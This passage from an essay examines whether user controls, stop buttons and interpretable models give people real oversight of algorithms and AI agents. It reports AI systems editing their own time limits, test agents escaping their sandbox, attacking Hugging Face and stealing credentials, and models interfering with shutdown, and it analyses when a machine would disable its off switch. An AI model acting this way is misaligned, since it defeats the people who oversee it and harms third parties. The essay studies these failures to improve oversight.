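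Settings might still mislead people in a different way. *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. One was a "popularity" slider for a Twitter feed, which in its placebo version just shuffled the posts. The slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When posts didn't fit the setting, participants easily found reasons to think they did.

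Three of the same researchers helped test the effect again, and it mostly disappeared. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 US adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a working popularity slider, some a placebo slider and some no setting at all. Others had a button that only swapped the first two threads, to test whether people just like clicking things. The largest difference in average satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to 0.13 of a point on the seven-point scale. Follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users also found little difference.

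Only about 30 per cent of the people who had a slider used it. Those who did felt slightly more in control and were slightly more satisfied than those who didn't, and the placebo seemed to have about the same effect as the real slider. Because people chose whether to use the slider, comparing users with non-users gives weaker evidence than comparing the randomly assigned groups. Still, it gives no sign that people could tell the real slider from the placebo.

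Hsu and colleagues offer a good explanation for the larger effect in 2018. The earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the placebo slider brought up new ones, although they were picked at random. In the newer experiment, people could get more posts by scrolling. Some of the earlier participants may have been pleased with the extra posts rather than fooled by the slider's label.

Merely offering people a setting can affect their opinions. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026), in *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, showed people identical posts from an invented platform and offered half of them a filter. Those who got the offer were more satisfied with the platform, so a company that measured only satisfaction would count the filter as a success. But those who accepted the filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar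 people did who had no such choice.

A setting can also do only part of what its label suggests. Hsu and colleagues report that Facebook let users restrict their data to "Friends Only" but still shared it with outside apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. Users were unlikely to discover the sharing themselves, because their own screens would have looked the same.

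### Telling a feed to stop

Feedback buttons on video sites are easier to assess, because researchers can count what the site recommends afterwards. The largest such test, now mainly of historical interest, is a study of YouTube that the non-profit Mozilla published in 2022. It included nearly 23,000 participants and nearly 568 million videos, according to Fortune (2022).

In the experiment described in Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, participants installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups, which determined whether a click sent YouTube a "dislike", a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from their history, or nothing. Research assistants then judged how similar rejected videos were to later recommendations in about 40,000 pairs, and a machine-learning model trained on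 their judgements estimated similarity for the rest.

Every button reduced unwanted recommendations, but "dislike" and "not interested" made very little difference, and even the most effective buttons prevented less than half. The effect was clearer when the button let users give a specific instruction. Without any feedback, about 0.4 per cent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. After users clicked "don't recommend channel", this fell to about 0.1 per cent, though they would reasonably expect zero. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some people had gone back to the channel themselves, but it thought this unlikely to explain every case.

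The two weakest buttons in Mozilla's experiment failed the third part of the test for a working lever. They moved recommendations in the right direction, but by much less than people would expect. Mozilla concluded that YouTube isn't very interested in what its users want, but the experiment can't show that because it measured recommendations, not the company's motives.

More recent evidence from TikTok is better in one respect, because the researchers could give several accounts the same viewing history. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created automated accounts that watched videos on one topic, then copied that history into new accounts, which could behave differently from that point on. This is close to running the same loan files at two settings, which ordinary users can't do.

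In the first comparison, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked each one "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share in a feed with no personal history, so the button worked almost exactly as users would hope here.

The "Not Interested" button was less dependable when Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 15 runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting. It worked better than skipping in 10 runs and about equally well in the other 5. Some accounts then started watching the topic again. In 5 of the 15 runs, an account that had used the button then got significantly more of the topic than a matching account that kept using it. The same happened in 11 runs for accounts that had only skipped, compared with matching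 accounts that kept skipping.

Whether such a relapse is a fault depends on what the user wanted. Someone who got tired of cooking videos and later became interested again would probably be happy to see them return. Someone trying to give up sports betting may have pressed the button so that a weak moment wouldn't bring betting videos back. TikTok receives the same signals in both cases, so a single button can't serve both people.

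The two studies tested the buttons under different conditions, so they don't establish that TikTok's are better than YouTube's. Kaplan and colleagues' automated accounts had no competing interests and rejected every video they identified as on the topic, whereas Mozilla's participants were real people who chose what to reject and when. Real users also have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the "Share" menu or behind a long press. When Mozilla put a one-click button on the screen, participants appeared to give feedback about twice as often.

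Better-designed controls may help. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built Pilot, a set of controls that people can use while browsing the social network Bluesky, and report that it increased users' sense of agency. But given the placebo experiments, a greater sense of agency is not enough to show that the feed changed as users intended.

### Adjusting the explanation instead of the system

Some settings change only a system's explanations of its outputs. For example, the loan officer might have sliders that control which inputs appear in her explanations without changing the scores. They could still help her if experimenting with them taught her how the model works.

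Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, 2026) tested this in Karlsruhe with 64 students, mostly from technical subjects. A counterfactual explanation describes small changes to a case that would have reversed the model's decision, such as "with 2,000 euros less debt, the answer would have been yes". Earlier studies had often compared an interactive display with a static one that contained less information, so any benefit could have come from the information rather than the control. Here, all participants could request as many explanations as they liked for the same ten cases.

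The inputs were called A to E, so nobody could guess their effects from everyday knowledge. Only three of the five affected the outcome. One group got explanations with fixed settings. A second group got explanations with settings that the computer changed at random each time. The third group used sliders to make an input more or less likely to change in the explanations, or to exclude it. After half an hour, everyone answered questions about which inputs mattered and what the model would predict for new cases.

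| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | Settings chosen by participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases and explanations requested | 62.55 | 98.62 | 124.14 |
| Understanding, tested (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Understanding, self-rated (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

Participants who could change the settings explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings but learned no more. They were also the most frustrated, and were no more satisfied with the explanations. They tended to exclude inputs, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as a way to simplify the task. Part of their effort probably went into working out what the sliders did.

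This result doesn't fit the idea that control makes people overconfident. The people with the most control rated their understanding lowest, although they did about as well on the test as the others. Perhaps using the sliders made them notice how much they hadn't explored. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and a model with five inputs may be too simple for sliders to be of much use. Cheng and colleagues had earlier found that interactive explanations improved understanding but took more time. Control may still help people who already have a hypothesis to test.

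### Written instructions

The most common way to steer a language model is to give it a written instruction. A user who writes "treat incomplete files with caution" changes the text the model receives but not the model itself. The instruction then influences the output alongside everything else in that text, including material the user didn't write. In the hint experiments described earlier, a remark about a professor's opinion changed many answers, though nobody had told the models to follow it.

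A model may also fail to follow some of its instructions when it is given many at once. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by having them write a business report that included a list of required words, each counted as one instruction. With 500 instructions, the best model followed 68 per cent. Newer models may well do better, and few people would write 500 rules by hand. But a company's policies can add up to a long list, and the user wouldn't know in advance which rules the model would drop.

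The wording of an instruction affects how well she can predict the result. "Be cautious" indicates a direction but no amount, so she can't say whether five extra refusals would be too few or too many. She can check "Recommend refusal if yearly debt payments exceed half of income" file by file. It may be a worse lending rule, but she will notice if the model doesn't follow it.

With AI agents, more can go wrong between the instruction and the result, because an agent has to turn the user's goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can depart from what the user meant at either step. Passi and Singh call this the "goal-plan-execution gap." The agent that tried to delete shared branches when a user asked it to clean up old ones had, in a sense, followed its instruction.

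### Permission rules

A permission rule changes what an agent can do, whatever the model writes. It might bar the agent from a folder, block a type of command or require approval before a payment. Ordinary software can enforce such a rule, so it doesn't depend on the model interpreting an instruction correctly. Permission rules are therefore the most predictable of these controls, provided they cover every route to the forbidden result and the agent can't change them.

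Passi and Singh describe a case that shows why the second condition matters. Sakana AI built a system called the AI Scientist to run experiments, and limited how long each one could take. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Because the system could rewrite the limit, the limit couldn't reliably constrain it. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but the remedy is to put the limit where the system can't change it.

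Blocking every way of causing the same harm is harder. A rule that blocks the command for deleting files doesn't stop a command that overwrites them with blanks. Stricter rules avoid this by allowing only a short list of actions, but then the agent can't do much of the work people want it for. Users may then loosen the rules, as many Claude Code users have done. When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions. Users have that control only if the software recognises which actions are consequential.

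### Changing the activations directly

Researchers can also bypass words and change a model's internal activations while it runs. In its simplest form, activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + α × v

Here v is a direction associated with some concept, such as caution, and α sets how strongly to push in that direction. One way to find v is to take the average activations for texts that express the concept and subtract the average for texts that don't. A sparse autoencoder's features can also supply directions. In the earlier experiment, replacing "Texas" with "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento", which shows that interventions on a model's internals can work very well in a single case.

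AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well such methods work across many concepts, using the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. A judge model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appeared, whether the answer still did what the user had asked, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a 0 on any question makes the overall score 0, so a method could not score well by forcing a concept into gibberish.

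Asking the model in words worked best. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training, came second, and steering with sparse autoencoders was not competitive with either. This gives some reason to doubt that reading a model's internals would also provide a better way to control it.

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), Wu and colleagues later trained the steering directions differently and brought steering much closer to the performance of prompting, on Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters. When the aim was to suppress a concept, their method also withstood manipulative prompts that defeated a written instruction. That is an advantage if the steering is meant to restrain the person typing the prompts.

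Side effects are a more serious obstacle for an overseer. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of a steering direction varied greatly between inputs, and for some was the opposite of what was intended. In a small Microsoft model, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) strengthened a feature linked to refusing harmful requests. The model resisted manipulation better but did worse on ordinary tests unrelated to refusal. All these experiments used fairly small models, so the figures may not carry over to the largest ones. But if the bank's "caution" slider worked this way, raising it might make the model less cautious about some applicants and worse at arithmetic for the rest.

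### Is a weak lever better than none?

A control that changes little may still be worth having if people won't use a good system without it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast more accurately as a result. How far they could adjust them made little difference, which Kölmel and colleagues summarise as people wanting some control rather than greater control.

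This was a real lever, unlike the placebo slider, and a tight limit keeps its cost low. However badly someone adjusts a forecast,

error after adjustment ≤ algorithm's error + largest adjustment allowed.

Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are off by 15 points on average and people forecasting alone are off by 20. If people may adjust each of the algorithm's forecasts by at most 2 points, their average error can't exceed 17, so those who switch to the algorithm because they can adjust it will still be more accurate on average than they were alone. With a limit of 10 points, their average error could reach 25, which is worse than forecasting alone.

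I find no good case here for a fake lever.

A small but real control makes people more willing to use the algorithm, and a company that offers a fake one risks losing their trust when they find out. Defending a fake control also requires evidence that the system performs better at what the person wants. With forecasts, people can eventually check whether the person or the algorithm was closer to the outcome. A video feed that keeps people watching longer may work better for the company but worse for someone who wanted to stop.

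Limiting how far people can adjust a system's output prevents large harmful changes, but it also prevents large corrections, which makes such adjustments inadequate for oversight. If a mistyped income puts an applicant's score 40 points too low, an officer who may adjust it by only 2 points can notice the mistake and still have to leave the score 38 points too low. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who could adjust the algorithm were more likely to believe it performed better than they did. That belief was useful when it was true, but it might make the officer less inclined to look for the mistyped income.

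## Does a stop button give control?

A stop button gives control only if somebody can use it in time and the system is safe once it is off. The loan officer who may adjust scores by only 2 points might prefer a button that takes the scoring model offline. To prevent harm this way, she would have to notice that something is wrong, work out which system is causing it, decide that stopping is worth the disruption, and press the button before the refusals take effect. The bank would also need a safe way to carry on without the model, because pressing the button will make things worse if the bank's software treats a missing score as a refusal.

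If each of these five steps independently succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the button would prevent the harm only about 59 per cent of the time. In practice, the steps aren't independent, because a fast and confusing failure makes all of them harder. Passi and Singh raise the same problem with AI agents, where a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

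### An attack that OpenAI noticed a week late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well the models could exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents were looking for material that would help them solve the test tasks.

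| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | An alert reported agents probing the research network | Staff on call advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of an internal service that agents had overloaded | Took the service offline, then resumed the security tests on 7 July |
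| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Did not notice |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity inside OpenAI | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Investigators found signs of a link to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July, separate activity by agents inside OpenAI's systems triggered an alert, and staff investigating it found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. This exchange took place a week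 after the attack ended.

A warning is of little use for stopping a system until it reaches someone with the authority to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. An internal team saw agents using a shared message board in May, and the staff who handled the June alert also knew about it. But in early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

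Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also analysed the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore can't confirm what staff knew in May and June or how well the company responded after the attack.

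### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Noticing a failure immediately may not help if nobody can find the cause. On 1 August 2012, senior staff at the US trading firm Knight Capital saw unwanted shareholdings piling up as soon as the stock market opened. The firm kept sending faulty orders for about 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

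Knight had been installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician had missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order activated it. The code was meant to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not retested the code. The server therefore kept sending orders without limit, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

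Knight's staff had already been sent information that could have identified the fault. Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the order router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the old code. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody used them to find the fault even after the market opened.

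The firm's monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits that positions were supposed to stay within. The unwanted shares were accumulating in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares came from. They tried to fix the problem by undoing the latest change, which is often a sensible response to a new fault. But the fault was on the one server that hadn't received the new software. Removing the software from the other seven, where it was working correctly, made them run the old code as well, and the flood of orders got worse.

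Knight's staff were trying to repair the system while it was still trading. They could have stopped it without knowing why it was failing, as long as they knew which system to disconnect. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If staff couldn't tell which system was at fault, they could have disconnected the whole firm, but few employees would have wanted to order that on their own authority because Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

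### Deciding to stop, and doing it in time

The staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June understood more about their problem than Knight's staff had. They had traced the alert to agents in a particular test and knew how the agents were communicating. They still advised, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that stopping wasn't required.

Such decisions are hard because stopping a system disrupts work immediately, while the harm it would prevent is uncertain. If the loan officer shuts down the model and it turns out to have been working, every applicant that day has to wait, and her manager can blame her for the delay. If she leaves it running and it turns out to be faulty, the blame may fall on whoever built it. OpenAI now plans to define in advance which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, how they must respond, and who may pause or terminate a system. This should make it easier for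 an employee to order a stop, if the rules also cover behaviour that looks fairly harmless at first.

Even a correct decision to stop a system can come too late. On 19 July, the alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from the company's store of credentials. Three minutes before responders began stopping the tests, one agent solved its task, much as Wiener had feared when he argued that a machine may finish before people understand it. OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

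Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the faulty orders continued. This average is only a rough guide, because the attempted repair made the later minutes worse and Knight took the loss when it got rid of the shares. Still, a rule telling staff to disconnect after five minutes of unexplained trading could probably have saved most of the money.

### The switch worked and the aircraft still crashed

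On 10 March 2019, the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX switched off MCAS, the automated system that was pushing the aircraft's nose down, but still could not regain control. MCAS lowered the nose by adjusting the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. It relied on a single sensor, which had started to send false readings. The main findings are in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020), which FlightGlobal summarised.

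The crew used the cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor and kept it disconnected for 2 minutes and 33 seconds. During that time, MCAS commanded the nose down again, with no effect. In terms of the five steps, the pilots had noticed the problem, recognised what to switch off, decided to switch it off, and done so while the aircraft was still flying.

But the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it. To keep the nose up, the pilots had to pull on their control columns with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms). The captain asked the first officer to "pull with me". With the motor disconnected, they could move the stabiliser back only by turning a cockpit wheel by hand about 40 times. The first officer tried and reported that it was not working.

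The aircraft was then flying at about 340 knots. When investigators recreated the flight in a simulator, pilots could not turn the wheel at speeds above 220 knots with the stabiliser in that position. Levin reports in *Ethiopia says Boeing pilot training for Max jet was inadequate* that tests in a Boeing simulator pointed to the same conclusion. The crew might have been able to turn the wheel if they had slowed down, so excessive speed was part of the problem.

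Shortly afterwards, the flight recorder registered commands from the pilots' electric trim switches, which showed that somebody had reconnected the motor. That also reactivated MCAS, and the flight lasted another 33 seconds. The interim report doesn't explain why the crew reconnected the motor. They may have done it because they couldn't turn the wheel. The switch that stopped MCAS had also disabled the motor, which was the easiest way to undo what MCAS had done.

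The same switches had worked a few months earlier on another 737 MAX, operated by Lion Air, when its crew faced the same kind of fault on the flight before its crash in October 2018. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted by AirInsight, that crew eventually recognised that the stabiliser was moving by itself, used the cut-out switches, and completed the flight by turning the wheel by hand. The report also found that nothing in the cockpit immediately directed the crews to the correct procedure, so it was inappropriate to rely on their remembering it. Whether the switches gave pilots control depended on the aircraft's speed and the stabiliser's position when they were used, so their success on one flight did not show that they would work on another.

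Switching off a system prevents further harm but doesn't undo the harm already done. Knight still owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares after the orders stopped. If the loan officer takes the model offline at noon, somebody still has to find and reverse the morning's wrong refusals.

### Would a machine leave its switch alone?

In these cases, people could at least operate the switch. A machine that pursues a goal might have a reason to stop them, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a machine would do better by leaving its switch alone.

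The game has two players, a machine and a person. The machine moves first. It can act at once without asking the person, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but isn't certain what that is.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Then

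value of acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

value of waiting for a perfect overseer = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine does better by waiting because the overseer will stop it only when the action is bad, so her decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational overseer, the machine never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it considers both a good and a bad outcome possible.

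Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad:

value of waiting = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is greater than 2 only if e is below 0.4, the probability that the action is bad. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine should wait only if the overseer is wrong less often than the machine would be if it acted alone. If the machine were 95 per cent sure the action was good, her error rate would have to be below 5 per cent. The loan officer faced the same problem, because her overrides had to become more accurate as the model improved.

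A machine that is certain of what the person wants has no reason to let someone who might make a mistake decide whether to switch it off. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a machine can be certain and wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, in a different version of the game, that if the person's judgement is imperfect, the machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

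A machine made as uncertain as possible about what people want would defer to them more often, but it would be less able to choose useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grew when the machine had more actions to choose from. They advise designers to make the machine's uncertainty match how much it really doesn't know.

### What the game assumes

The single error rate e hides a difference that matters for oversight. If c is the overseer's catch rate and f her false override rate, then in the numerical example

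value added by the switch = 4c − 6f.

A perfect overseer adds 4, while one who approves everything adds nothing, even though the switch works and the machine always waits for her decision. An overseer who never stopped a good action but caught 13.6 per cent of bad ones, the same catch rate as Anthropic's testers, would add only about 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more favourable model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, a person chooses wrongly just under half the time when the action is worth 1 or −1, but 27 per cent of the time when it is worth 10 or −10. The model is reasonable for someone who understands the stakes, but it doesn't fit someone who approves a dangerous command without reading it.

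The game also assumes that switching off is harmless. If it did 5 units of harm in the example, waiting for a perfect overseer would be worth 4 instead of 6, and the overseer's error rate would have to be below about 18 per cent, instead of 40, for waiting to be worthwhile. If it did 10 units of harm, as much as the bad action, even a perfect overseer would add nothing. The Ethiopian crew's situation was closer to this than to the original game.

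The game leaves out most of the steps that failed in the real cases. The machine announces its action and waits as long as necessary, so the person doesn't have to notice anything or hurry. OpenAI's agents gave no notice before they attacked Hugging Face. The game also involves only one decision, and the machine can learn what the person wants only from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the machine had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

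The result therefore gives a reason to build machines that are uncertain about their aims, but it doesn't show that existing AI systems have this uncertainty or won't disable their off switches. In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though researchers disagree about whether this shows a tendency towards self-preservation or only a strong drive to finish the task under unclear instructions.

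### Stops that don't wait for a person

An automatic stop avoids the first four steps by halting the system when a measurement crosses a limit that people set in advance. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second, which is too fast for a person to act on but not for an automatic stop.

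A US rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders beyond a preset financial limit. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

Automatic stops catch only the failures that their settings cover. Knight's order router had a control that limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it didn't apply to customer orders for the opening auction that were sent before the market opened, including the 212 orders that caused the disaster. In October 2011, another Knight system had mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a control that stopped that system from quoting prices after a trade, but didn't check whether its other systems needed a similar one.

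Stock exchanges use automatic stops called circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally halts trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent halts it again, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. The halts stopped trading as designed, but it is harder to say whether they reduced losses, because nobody can observe the same days without them.

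In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading after falls of 5 and 7 per cent. It closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended it. Traders may have rushed to sell as prices approached the limit because they feared being unable to sell later, so the breaker may have helped to cause the falls that triggered it.

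A market-wide breaker is also unlikely to catch an error like Knight's, which involved buying some shares and selling others. The loan officer's bank would have a similar difficulty if it held all refusal letters whenever the model refused twice as many people as usual in an hour. That would catch a fault that affected most applicants, such as a broken feed of income data, but not one customer's mistyped income. Holding letters for a few hours is fairly safe, and so is halting a market for 15 minutes. An aircraft can't pause in the air, so it needs an automatic system that can keep flying after a fault.

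Somebody also has to decide when to restart the system, which requires diagnosing the problem even if the automatic stop didn't. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and restarted its security tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents got back on the internet by a route the company hadn't known about.

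## What does a system lose when it is made understandable?

An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow its computation. On many tables of data, such as credit files, it is as accurate, or nearly as accurate, as an opaque model, but it can be much less accurate when the task involves language. With an interpretable model, the loan officer's bank could find out faster what went wrong after an automatic stop. The list of deductions on the officer's screen would be the calculation itself, so nobody would have to ask whether the list matched what the model did.

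The bank's simpler model might make more mistakes, take more computing to build or run, or give its answers more slowly. Applicants who learned its rules might also adjust their files to suit them. These drawbacks don't always occur together, although people often speak of a single trade-off between performance and understanding. For example, a model can take more computing to build without losing any accuracy.

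### Three rules and 130 questions

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. One of her main examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested after release. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person.

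A program called CORELS searched data from Broward County in Florida and produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, or if the person is of any age and has more than three earlier offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the same data, this model and COMPAS, the proprietary risk score used in the county, had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms.

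A short form is also less likely to contain a clerical mistake. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. Rudin argues that such errors can make a complicated model less accurate in practice than it was in testing.

COMPAS is a fairly weak benchmark, because experts designed it by hand rather than fitting it to data with a learning algorithm. But Rudin also cites research in which interpretable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods. The evidence closest to the loan office comes from a 2018 competition on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did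 just as well on the data, and a team that included her won a prize with one.

Rudin has a professional stake in these comparisons, and methods for predicting from tables have improved since 2018, so the gap may no longer be small. She suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The bank would then have a figure for its own kind of data, which would be more useful to it than an average over other people's data.

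Rudin's claim is also limited to data whose columns already mean something, such as the number of missed payments. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. For images, she describes networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the typical head of a clay-colored sparrow, and add up the similarities to reach an answer. So far these have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, though they are harder to train.

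### Why a simple model may be as good

Rudin's explanation is that limited data rarely single out one best model. On a few thousand loan files, a model that relies heavily on income and one that relies on debts may make about the same number of mistakes, even if they disagree about many applicants. Rudin calls the models with close to the best accuracy the "Rashomon set". If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to follow.

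A large set of nearly equally accurate models probably includes a simple one, but all of them could be complicated. Rudin infers that these sets are often large because very different algorithms tend to perform similarly on the same data. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one.

A program can search for such a model by minimising

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules,

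where λ is the accuracy one would give up to have one rule fewer. With λ at 0.01, a model with four rules and 30 per cent errors scores 0.34, and one with ten rules and 26 per cent errors scores 0.36, so the program prefers the shorter model. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, and the search is extremely hard in the worst case. CORELS nevertheless found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute, because its designers had proved that it could skip most of the possibilities. Older programs took shortcuts and might use 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate. Some of the reputation of simple models for being inaccurate may come from these programs.

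Even with better algorithms, skilled people still have to choose meaningful inputs, clean the data and decide what would count as understandable to the model's users. Rudin accepts that many organisations have no analysts who can do this, but she thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm.

Making a system understandable can also make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. But because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate final models were simple ones. Comparing methods on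 the same finished dataset does not measure this benefit.

### Should a hospital give up accuracy for understanding?

Medicine has long relied on treatments that worked for reasons nobody knew. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons once removed as much breast tissue as they could because one such theory held that this would stop cancer from returning, and they continued until clinical trials showed it was false.

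*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to several authors who have suggested that putting interpretability first in medicine may be a "lethal prejudice". On that view, a hospital should ask for proof that a system does a particular job well and shouldn't insist on knowing how. Suppose an opaque system detects 95 of every 100 tumours and an interpretable one detects 92. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, the interpretable system would miss 30 more.

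This argument conflicts with Rudin's less than it seems to. She claims that there is often no gap in accuracy, while the medical argument is about what to do when there is one. If two systems are equally accurate, neither argument gives a reason to choose the opaque one. The harder disagreement is over what counts as proof of accuracy.

Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a neural network that estimated which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who could safely go home, it might have denied patients with asthma the treatment that was keeping them alive. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct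 the weight given to asthma.

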